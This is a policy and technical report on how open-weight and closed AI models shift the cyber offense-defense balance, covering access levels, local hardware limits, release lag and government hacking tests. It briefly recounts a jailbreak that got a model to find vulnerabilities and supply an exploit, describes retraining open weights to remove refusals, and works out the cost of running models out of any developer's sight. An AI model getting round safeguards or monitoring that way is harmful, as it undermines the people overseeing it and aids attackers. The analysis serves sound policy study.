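# Offense and defense when individuals have capable AI models

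## The offense-defense balance and what wide access to AI could change

The offense-defense balance compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with those a defender needs to prevent it. Scholars of war developed the idea to explain when states have reason to fear their neighbors, and researchers now also apply it to computer security, propaganda and biological weapons. It comes up often in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) because the same AI model can help both sides. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help attackers break in and defenders fix the flaws. People disagree about how the balance changes when almost anyone can use such a model, and the answer depends a good deal on the terms of access.

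### A ratio of costs

In military studies, *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to capture territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) quotes an example from the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones. If conquering a neighbor that spends $1 million on defense takes an army costing $3 million, the balance is 3:1. A fall to 2:1 would favor the attacker, and a rise to 4:1 would favor the defender. The same ratio applies to cyberattacks, although no territory changes hands. The attacker pays for skilled labor, computing and tools, and the defender pays for testing, repairs and monitoring.

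Garfinkel and Dafoe point out two weaknesses in Lynn-Jones's version. It implies that if $3 million just beats $1 million, then $6 million just beats $2 million, although the ratio may well change as both sides spend more. It also treats success as all or nothing, which is a poor fit for an attack on a power grid. They instead let A be the attacker's investment, D the defender's, and F(A, D) the degree of success the attacker can expect. For a chosen level of success S*, the balance is D divided by the smallest A at which F(A, D) equals S*. This inverts Glaser and Kaufmann's fraction, so a larger number means an easier attack, and Lynn-Jones's 3:1 becomes one third.

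Garfinkel and Dafoe also hold that a balance exists only relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. There is no single balance for AI, or even for cyber conflict. For example, stealing a small firm's customer records and shutting down a refinery require different resources from both attackers and defenders.

In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton studied Stuxnet, the cyber operation against Iran's nuclear program, and argued that any measurement of the balance must count an operation's value to both sides as well as its cost. An attacker facing a 3:1 ratio will still go ahead if the expected gain is large enough. Slayton also found that the balance depends on the skill of the organizations involved, and that attackers lose some of their advantage when the target is physical equipment.

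### Capability, harm and uplift

A model's effect on the offense-defense balance depends on more than its capability. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) identify six factors: raw capability, who can access a system, how easily people can modify it, how it spreads, what safeguards it has, and the society around it. They note that the same system can favor offense in one field and defense in another. A higher score on a hacking test therefore shows that a model has become stronger, but not whether attackers or defenders gain more from the improvement.

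Total harm from attacks differs from the offense-defense balance because it also depends on how many people attack and how much each victim loses. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes a large class of companies that run old software, employ few security staff and install fixes late. Breaking into one of them costs little compared with a good defense. Murphy and Stone say many of these companies still escape attack because trained attackers are scarce and choose more lucrative targets. So harm can be modest even when the balance strongly favors attackers, and it can grow with no change in the balance if more people become attackers. Attack counts are therefore a poor guide to the balance, and they also depend on detection. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, cautions that a rise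 in observed attacks may reflect AI assistance or simply better detection.

Uplift is what a person can do with a model beyond what the same person could do without it. Researchers measure it by giving one group a model and another group only, say, an internet connection, and comparing their results. This measures the change for one side, whereas the offense-defense balance compares attackers with defenders. Using Lynn-Jones's numbers again, a tool that halved the attacker's costs would lower the ratio from 3:1 to 1.5:1. If it also halved the defender's costs, the ratio would return to 3:1, even though both sides had gained a large uplift. An experiment that gave models only to would-be attackers would produce the same result in both cases.

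### Models, flaws and fixes

A current AI model is, in practical terms, a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that runs it. Training sets the weights, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that it costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. Inference, which means running the finished model to get answers, costs far less, and anyone with the file and a large enough computer can do it. Possession of the weights matters so much because a person who obtains them gets the product of the training without paying for it.

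A model that only answers questions leaves its user to act on the answers. An agent is a model that uses software tools over many steps to reach a goal. It might read a program's code, run a test, look at the error, change its plan and try again, with little or no human help.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could use to make it do what its owner does not want. For example, a web form that does not check what people type into it may let a stranger read the database behind it. To use a vulnerability, an attacker needs an exploit, which is a working method of taking advantage of the flaw. Writing one has traditionally been slow, skilled work. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, but it protects only the machines that have it installed. A "zero-day" is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has had no days to fix.

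AI models now do much of this work quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model took 31 minutes in a test to turn a publicly known flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, into a working exploit. AI is also unusually well suited to conflict over software. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that training a model and using it form a tight feedback loop in this field because everything involved is already digital. Murphy and Stone add that companies have commercial reasons to make models good at code, and that an attacker can work from a laptop, without the laboratory that making a bioweapon requires.

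### Three levels of access

Bengio and colleagues list seven ways to share a model, from keeping it entirely private to publishing its weights, code and data without restrictions. For attack and defense, the main differences are between three levels of access: vetted users only, the public through a service that the developer monitors, and anyone who downloads the weights (an open-weight model). Models at the first two levels are closed, meaning that users reach them only through the developer's service.

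| What the developer can still do | Vetted users only | Public, monitored service | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | Yes, and it knows who the users are | Yes, mostly by automated means | No, when people run the model on their own machines |
| Refuse requests | Yes, though it permits more | Yes, request by request | Only through training that users can undo |
| Ban a user | Yes | Yes, by closing accounts | No |
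| Withdraw the model | Yes | Yes, for everyone at once | No, because copies remain |

Anthropic offers the same underlying model at both closed levels, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to everyone and carries safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations must apply for Mythos. The two differ in ability only where the safeguards apply. On one test of scientific research, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable. Even after vetting, Mythos customers must by default let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Axios reports that OpenAI has a similar arrangement, giving unrestricted use of its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners.

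Public AI services enforce refusals largely through classifiers, small AI systems that check a conversation for dangerous requests or answers and block them. Classifiers can fail, but the developer can replace them. Poireault (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that in June 2026 Anthropic reviewed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that defeats a model's safeguards. The researchers used it to get Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities and, in one case, supply an exploit. Anthropic put in a new classifier, which by its own figures blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, which defenders do a lot of.

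The Amazon report led the US government to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from both models. The order reached the company at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for every user. It restored access on July 1, after the government lifted the controls.

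Nobody could have carried out that order on an open-weight model. Websites that host the files can take them down, which stops casual users, but anyone with a saved copy can keep using it or upload it again. Users can also retrain the model on harmful examples until it stops refusing, and a developer who later fixes a fault cannot make anyone adopt the fix. Developers therefore have almost all their influence before release. Bengio and colleagues describe removing dangerous material from the training data as a comparatively strong method. It resists later retraining about ten times as well as defences added after training, though the model may also lose some useful knowledge.

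Openness has benefits, including some for defenders. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model for faults, poorer institutions can adapt it to their needs, and a hospital can run it without sending patient data to another company. The table leaves out a middle case, in which someone steals a closed model. The stolen model would be as far beyond its developer's control as a published one. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, though they doubted that AI data centers could withstand the most capable attackers.

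### The argument for reliance on defensive AI

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner summarizes an argument common among people who work on AI safety. The argument is that AI keeps improving at coding and scientific research, that at some point those skills could make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, and that enough people would try. Many who reason this way conclude that governments should stop the models from spreading. Toner prefers to use the time before a capability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare for it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise urges more work on adaptation, as a complement to controls on the models themselves.

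A more specific argument concerns the form that adaptation will take:

1. Capable models will reach individuals beyond any supervision.
2. This adds more to attack than to defense.
3. Defenders can keep up only by deploying AI themselves.

Societies will therefore come to rely on defensive AI, meaning AI systems that prevent, detect or stop attacks, including attacks made with AI. A society relies on a system, rather than just using it, when it can no longer withdraw the system and remain acceptably safe.

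Premise 1 would be false if developers stopped publishing the weights of strong models and nobody stole them, if such models stayed too large for any computer an individual controls, or if someone found safeguards that survive retraining. It also depends on what "capable" means. If it means "able to write working exploits", the premise becomes permanently true once a model that can do this is downloadable, even if the frontier (the most capable models of the day) is far ahead by then. If it means "as good as the frontier", the premise is false for as long as open-weight models lag behind, a delay that Bengio and colleagues put at under a year in early 2026.

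Premise 2 concerns the ratio, so evidence that attackers have gained is not enough to establish it. It would be false if wide access lowered defenders' costs by at least the same proportion as attackers', for example because software makers used the same models to remove flaws before release. The literature is divided. Lohn collected nine arguments for an offensive advantage in cyber conflict and nine for a defensive one. The premise could also be true for some defenders and false for others. Murphy and Stone expect large technology companies to quickly use AI to improve their defenses, and companies that already neglect basic security to suffer.

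Premise 3 would be false if ordinary measures were enough. Bengio and colleagues list several that need no AI: a second proof of identity at login, networks divided so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest, offline backups, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The premise could also be false if defenders used AI once and then no longer needed it. For example, the US defense research agency DARPA is funding work on automatically translating old code into a language that rules out a whole class of memory errors. If AI does the translating, the finished program still runs without it.

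The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that defenders will choose to keep up. Murphy and Stone observe that companies tend to raise their security spending sharply only after a successful attack, and that much of the damage from a breach falls on customers who had no say in that spending. A society could accept all three premises and still end up with more losses instead of more defensive AI.

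## Whether capable models can run on personal hardware

The first premise of the argument for reliance is that capable models will reach individuals beyond any supervision. Whether they do depends partly on what computers those individuals can use. In 2025, a single gaming graphics card could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier on exam-style tests. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 are more than ten times too large for the same card, even after compression. But a few expensive desktop computers can hold some of them, and people can rent larger machines by the hour.

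### Memory and speed

Memory decides whether a model is practical to run at all. The computer has to keep the model's parameters in fast memory, which on a gaming PC means the memory built into the graphics card. The amount it needs is roughly:

*memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory*

Developers often publish parameters as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, and users commonly compress them to 4 bits, or half a byte. At 4 bits, a model with 32 billion parameters needs about 16 GB. That fits on Nvidia's RTX 5090, the top gaming card of 2025, which has 32 GB and cost under $2,500 that year, according to the research group Epoch AI. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 320 billion parameters. At 4 bits, it needs about 160 GB, or five such cards.

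The working memory mostly holds the model's intermediate results for text it has already processed, so that it doesn't have to process that text again. Epoch AI assumes about 7 GB of stored results for 8,000 tokens (pieces of text averaging somewhat less than a word), plus 2 GB for the supporting software. This brings the 32-billion-parameter model to about 26 GB, still within the card's limit. But models that reason at length before answering can average 20,000 tokens of output, and the stored results for that much text would take about 16 GB, pushing the total over the limit. Developers can compress the stored results, but a home user who wants a long session still has to use a smaller or slower model.

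Speed is the next limit. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read every parameter the model uses. This sets a ceiling:

*tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token*

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from memory each second. The RTX 5090 graphics card reads about 1,800 GB a second, so a model that occupies 16 GB can generate at most about 110 tokens a second. An ordinary desktop's main memory is larger than the card's but delivers only around 90 GB a second. Running from main memory, the same model would generate fewer than six tokens a second, and a 160 GB model that used all its parameters for each token would need almost two seconds per token. People can therefore run models that are too large for their graphics card, but often too slowly for much use.

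Most of the largest open-weight models use a design called mixture of experts, which speeds them up by reducing the data the chip reads for each token. Much of the model is divided into separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The full GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion per token. At 4 bits, the chip reads about 20 GB per token, little more than for an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model. However, all 753 billion parameters have to stay in memory because the next token may need different experts.

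The table applies this arithmetic to four models at 4 bits. Raschka (2026) gives the size of Amazon's Ergo in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, and Epoch AI gives the size of Alibaba's small Qwen3 model.

| Model | Parameters (used per token) | Memory for parameters | Read per token | Fits a 32 GB card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-billion model | 32 billion (all) | 16 GB | 16 GB | Yes |
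| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 31 billion (3 billion) | 15 GB | 1.5 GB | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion (40 billion) | 377 GB | 20 GB | No |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion (55 billion) | 550 GB | 28 GB | No |

Personal hardware also includes desktops whose processor and graphics chip share one large pool of memory. Apple's 2025 Mac Studio was sold with up to 512 GB, for just under $10,000, and had a bandwidth of about 800 GB a second. By the formulas above, it could hold GLM-5.3 at 4 bits and generate up to 40 tokens a second. Without the mixture-of-experts design, the limit would be about two tokens a second. So whether a model of this size can run at home depends on how much the owner will spend, and $10,000 is a lot for a hobbyist but not for a criminal group.

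These limits also affect data centers. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips on memory and communication between chips, as well as raw computing speed.

### Quantization and distillation

Quantization compresses a model from 16 bits per parameter to 4. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number, so the software rounds each parameter to the nearest available value. It usually works on small groups of parameters and stores a scaling factor for each group. These scaling factors help explain why Epoch AI counts 0.54 bytes per parameter at 4 bits instead of 0.5.

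Rounding parameters to 4 bits usually reduces accuracy only slightly, but coarser rounding damages the output. Fitting GLM-5.3 Flash's 320 billion parameters into a gaming card's 32 GB would allow only 0.8 bits for each, with nothing left for working memory, so quantization alone cannot fit the model on the card.

Distillation makes a small model better than is usual for its size. Developers have a large model answer many questions, often with its reasoning written out, and then train the small model to produce similar answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, using answers from its much larger R1. The result scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, according to figures that Epoch AI collected. Alibaba's own version had scored 47%. In May 2025 DeepSeek used distillation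 to train an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 61%. Ten months earlier, Meta's model of about that size had scored 26%.

Improvements like these have done more for home users than increases in graphics card memory. The top gaming card's memory grew by one third over more than two years, from 24 GB on the RTX 4090 to 32 GB on the RTX 5090. At that rate, gaming cards would need about six more generations to hold GLM-5.3 Flash. They could run an equally capable model sooner only if it were smaller.

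### How far a gaming card lags behind the frontier

In 2025, Epoch AI measured the local lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and a model on one consumer machine matching it. The researchers first calculated the largest model that each generation of graphics card could hold at 4 bits, which was 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. They then compared the strongest open-weight models within those limits, up to August 2025, with the best models of any size. For each of four measures, they fitted a straight line to each group's scores over time and took the average distance between the two lines.

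| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning across many subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A composite of several tests | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024. The first three lags are similar partly because the composite index includes the other two tests. The lag in user preference was longer, but the gap was narrowing because small models were gaining 125 points a year on that measure while frontier models gained 80.

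Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than measured. It also assumes short sessions of 8,000 tokens. But it leaves out models that spill over into main memory, and including them would modestly shorten the lag for a user who can wait.

If the same lag still held, a model running on a gaming card would match Anthropic's Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, between December 2026 and June 2027. That estimate applies to tests like the four above, which mostly consist of single questions. An attacker needs a model that can carry out a long series of actions, and the evidence on that ability is less favorable to small models.

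The local lag cannot be shorter than the release lag, the delay before an open-weight model of any size catches up, because any downloadable model that runs on a gaming card is also an open-weight model. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts the release lag on cyber skills at 6 to 7 months. The leading open-weight model in that comparison, GLM-5.3, needs more than ten times the memory of an RTX 5090, so a model that fits on the card is probably further behind.

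### Local models on security tasks

Researchers have tested small models on hacking much less than large ones. McGrath (2026), in *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security*, cites a survey in which only about a quarter of the papers evaluated local or small models, while most relied on GPT-4 or similar cloud models. McGrath tested models on the OWASP Juice Shop, a deliberately flawed web store that people use to practice hacking. Each model ran inside a simple program that gave it basic tools for sending web requests. The models included Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, Qwen 3.5 with 27 billion and Devstral Small 2 with 24 billion, all small enough to run on an RTX 5090 graphics card when stored at 4 bits per parameter.

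In a summary of *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security*, Mark0 reports that the best pass rates on single-step attacks reached 98.5%. The models did much worse when one step depended on the result of another, which Mark0 describes as a gap between knowledge and execution. One attack they struggled with makes a website's database attach data from a second table to an ordinary reply. The attacker has to work out the shape of the original reply, build a matching request, find the names of the other tables and then extract their contents.

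Small errors add up quickly over many steps. If a model succeeded at each step 98.5% of the time and could not recover from a failure, it would complete a 50-step attack only 47% of the time. Real agents can retry, which helps if they detect the failure. The test may also overstate the models' ability, because solutions to the Juice Shop exercises are widely available online and may well have been in their training data.

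In early 2026, a gaming graphics card could run a model that exploited simple, well-known flaws, at least in a practice target. That ability is of some use against the poorly defended companies that Murphy and Stone describe, but it is far below the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos.

### Why cheaper inference does not mean smaller models

The price of AI has fallen quickly, and people sometimes take this as evidence that frontier models will soon run at home. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimated how fast the price of a fixed level of performance falls. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value at the time, the price of a given score fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and about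 12-fold a year on competition mathematics. They put the overall rate at 5- to 10-fold a year. They had only 21 prices for software engineering, the benchmark closest to hacking, and could not establish that prices there had fallen.

Roodman and Bye (2026) give a later, higher estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They found that the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold per year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The price of reaching a score falls at a rate of 75-fold per year when the score is first achieved, slowing to 4.7-fold per year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because companies can briefly charge a premium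 for a new capability before competitors catch up.

An older study by Epoch AI gave a much wider range, with prices falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues think these figures are higher partly because the study measured the price per token, and a newer model may cost less per token but use many more tokens to reach an answer.

Whether any of this helps a home user depends on the causes. Gundlach and colleagues separated them by looking at open-weight models alone. Any company with the hardware can sell access to those models, so competition should keep the markup small. The price of reaching a fixed score with open-weight models fell about 4.6-fold a year. Hardware of a given performance became about 30% cheaper each year, which explains a factor of 1.4. Dividing 4.6 by 1.4 leaves a factor of about 3 for better algorithms. Prices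 of closed models fell somewhat faster, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference to competition. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* points out that price cuts due to competition stop once sellers reach the competitive price, whereas technical progress may continue for longer.

Lower markups don't help home users, who don't pay them. Cheaper hardware does help, though memory on gaming cards has grown slowly. The 3-fold gain from algorithms only partly reflects smaller models. Gundlach and colleagues define algorithmic progress to include mixture of experts, which lowers the computation per token but not the memory a model needs. They also note that routing tokens between experts adds overhead that makes the design less efficient at small scale.

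Data centers also have the advantage of serving many people at once, so a chip can read the parameters from memory once and use them to write the next token for dozens of conversations. A person running the model at home needs the same full read to get a single token. A model can therefore be very cheap to use through a service but expensive to run alone. Luna's price is weak evidence of its size, and because the model is closed, nobody outside OpenAI can run it.

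A model can also become more expensive to run without getting larger. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training GLM-5.2 without changing the architecture, so it needs the same memory. Yet *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the cost per task on the Artificial Analysis index rose from $0.44 to $0.68 as the score improved. Gundlach and colleagues find that, across the industry, the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models are larger and reason for longer.

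Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, partly because closed frontier models are getting cheaper as well as smarter. This is persuasive if the threat is that ordinary customers will leave the closed services. But an attacker who fears being monitored or banned has a reason to use an open-weight model even when it is worse and costs more.

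### Long tasks on a slow machine

A home machine might be fast enough for short questions but too slow for serious attacks, which can take an agent thousands of steps. If a job took 100 million tokens and the model had to write all of them, a machine that writes 50 tokens a second would need about 23 days. By then the target might have installed a fix, or someone might have noticed the intrusion.

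The real time would usually be much shorter, because an agent reads far more than it writes, and most of what it reads is repeated. At each step it receives the whole history of the task again, including its instructions, the files it has opened and the output of its tools, and then adds perhaps a few lines. *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* describes how the research firm SemiAnalysis built a collection of such workloads from sessions with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code whose users had opted in. The firm removed the prompts and code but kept the length of each request, the amount of repeated text and the timing. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that the computer could reuse stored results for more than 95% of the input in these workloads.

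If the same share applied to the 100-million-token job, 5 million tokens would be new. Even if the model had to write all of them, the job would take about 28 hours instead of 23 days. Much of the new text would be tool output and files, which a model can read faster than it can write because the chip processes many input tokens at once.

But storing the earlier results takes memory, and home machines have little to spare. On Epoch AI's assumptions, the results for a million tokens of history would fill more than 800 GB. Newer models store them more compactly, and an agent can summarize old material and drop the rest. If the results still don't fit, the machine has to process the history again. At an assumed 2,000 tokens a second, reprocessing 95 million tokens would add about 13 hours. The whole job would then take a little under two days, slow compared with a data center but fast enough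 for many attacks.

An attacker can often wait for a slow model to finish, but waiting does not help if the task is beyond the model's ability. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that further training can enable a model to do things that no amount of extra computation at the time of use could. A small model that loses track of a multi-step attack may therefore still fail even if it runs for a month, so ability seems to limit home attackers more than speed does. The same piece says that users of capable models pay for inference every time, but that this burden may not last because the price of a given capability falls so fast.

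### Owning and renting

The limits of personal hardware matter less if people can rent something better. They can do this in two ways, which differ in who can see what the user is doing. One is to pay for a model as a service. Z.ai, for instance, offers GLM-5.3 for $1.40 per million tokens of new input, $0.26 for input it has already stored and $4.40 for output. With 95 million stored input tokens and 5 million output tokens, the job above would cost about $47. The company running the service can monitor and refuse requests.

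The other way is to rent the computer itself and install a downloaded model on it. The customer then decides what the model does and whether anyone keeps a log. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that open-weight models can run privately this way for only the cost of computing, with no data going back to the developer. A server with eight 80 GB data-center cards has 640 GB of memory, enough for GLM-5.3 at 4 bits with room for long sessions. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour per card, the server costs $24 an hour, so $2,500, the price of a gaming card, pays for about 100 hours.

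Server rents may rise, because demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the supply of computing, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026). But even at three times the assumed price, 28 hours on the server would cost about $2,000. An attacker who expects a ransom could afford that, though a bored teenager probably couldn't.

Renting a server leaves some supervision in place. The company that owns the server has a payment record, can see how much computing the customer uses and where the network traffic goes, and can switch the machine off after a complaint or court order. It does not normally read what a customer's model writes, so it is more likely to learn of an attack from the victim than to prevent it. A government could also require rental companies to verify their customers, although some customers would use false identities or companies in other countries.

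A machine at home has none of these checks. The owner needs no account, can disconnect the machine from the internet, and can keep the model for as long as the hardware works, so ownership is most valuable to people who are especially worried about being identified and to legitimate users with data they cannot send elsewhere. For most other purposes, an individual's access to a strong open-weight model depends on how much they can spend on renting hardware, not on their own graphics card. The first premise can therefore hold for models far too large for a home computer, if their developers publish the weights and rental companies do little to check their customers.

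## How soon restricted capabilities become downloadable

The release lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. On hacking tests in 2026, most estimates of the lag were between four and seven months. The first premise can therefore hold even if nobody publishes a frontier model, as long as models about half a year behind are good enough to do harm.

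### Measuring the lag

The usual method is to test an open-weight model, find the closed model that scored about the same, and subtract the release dates:

*release lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the closed model it matches*

For example, DeepSeek's R1 came out on January 20, 2025, and reached several scores that OpenAI's o1-preview had first reached on September 12, 2024, a lag of 4.3 months. This example comes from the data in *How far behind are open models?*, which measures the lag on 17 benchmarks. The paper sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time from when the first closed model crosses each threshold to when the first open-weight model does.

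This method counts only gaps that have already closed. If closed models gained an ability that no open-weight model matched for two years, that gap would not enter the average until the two years were over. A six-month lag therefore means that the best downloadable models are about as good as the closed models of six months ago. People often misread it as a prediction that downloadable models will match today's closed models in six months.

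The measured lag also depends on which release dates are used. Chinese companies often offer a new model through their own service first and publish the weights a week or two later, and until then they can still supervise its use. Epoch AI dates OpenAI's closed model o3 to its announcement in December 2024, but dates the public version to April 2025. Measuring from the announcement instead of the public release would add four months to any lag measured against o3.

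The release lag and the local lag (the delay before a model on one consumer machine catches up) both start from the closed frontier, so adding them overstates the wait. If the release lag is four months and the local lag is seven, a home user waits seven months, not eleven. The three-month difference is the time between a large open-weight model and an equally good one that fits on the machine.

### Government tests in the summer of 2026

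AISI published its first estimate for hacking skills in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The study used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. The easiest were meant for someone with a technical background but little security experience, while the eight hardest would normally need a specialist with ten or more years in the field. Each model got five attempts per task.

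Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as the best closed models of February, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. This four-month lag held at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

The other kind of test was the cyber range, a simulated network that a model must break into on its own. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, each depending on earlier ones, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

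AISI combined these results to estimate a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The open-weight models were also cheaper. A run of 100 million tokens on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, reached a similar result with a different method. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes downloading the weights, running them on CAISI's own servers and combining the results of many tests with item response theory. This statistical method from educational testing estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, so models can be placed on one scale even if they did not all take the same tests. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on hacking,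 putting it four months behind, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on general ability, putting it six months behind.

A month after GLM-5.2, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a much larger model. The two institutes jointly tested it before its weights were public. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable code and the patch and must build the most powerful exploit it can.

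Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest US models. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the leading US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

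But Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. The first model of any kind to do so was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, in April 2026. By date of first success, Kimi K3 was about three months behind, but it had not reached the six or seven successes in ten that the best closed models managed. The security company Irregular saw the same pattern on another set of long attacks. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that no publicly evaluated model could solve any of them at the end of 2025. Closed models solved their first in early 2026 and Kimi K3 followed within months, but the closed models remained more reliable and efficient.

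Reliability matters more to attackers who have a specific target. Someone trying to break into one particular company may get only a few attempts before the company notices, while a criminal who will take any victim can try a thousand companies and accept failing at most of them.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5

AISI warned in July that its estimate might no longer hold after the jump in closed models' abilities in the spring of 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well ahead of every open-weight model, and nobody knew whether open-weight models would catch up as quickly as before.

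AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, compares Moonshot's October model with the one Anthropic released in June. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, describes the three new ranges that AISI built for the comparison. "Doing Life" is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine and the weaker login methods switched off. The model starts inside the network and must complete 23 steps. In "Doing Life Advanced", it starts outside with no passwords, and its only way in is a vulnerable website. "Zero Energy" has no planted route, and a security review had found no way through it.

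| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 full attacks | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 (best attempt reached step 21 of 23) |
| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

These samples are too small to show which model is better. Three successes in ten attempts could come from a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The results do support AISI's weaker conclusion that the two models perform comparably, as do the averages on Doing Life (step 20 for Kimi and step 19 for Mythos). Kimi came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so the lag was still within the range AISI found in July.

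Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, adds that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42, excluding failed runs. Seven in ten attempts on Doing Life failed, so an attacker there would pay about $140 per success if failed runs cost the same as successful ones. Both figures are small compared with the wages of a skilled intruder.

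No one defended the ranges or responded to alerts, and the models faced no penalty for setting them off. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the models would do against a company that monitors its network, though they are more relevant to the many companies that don't.

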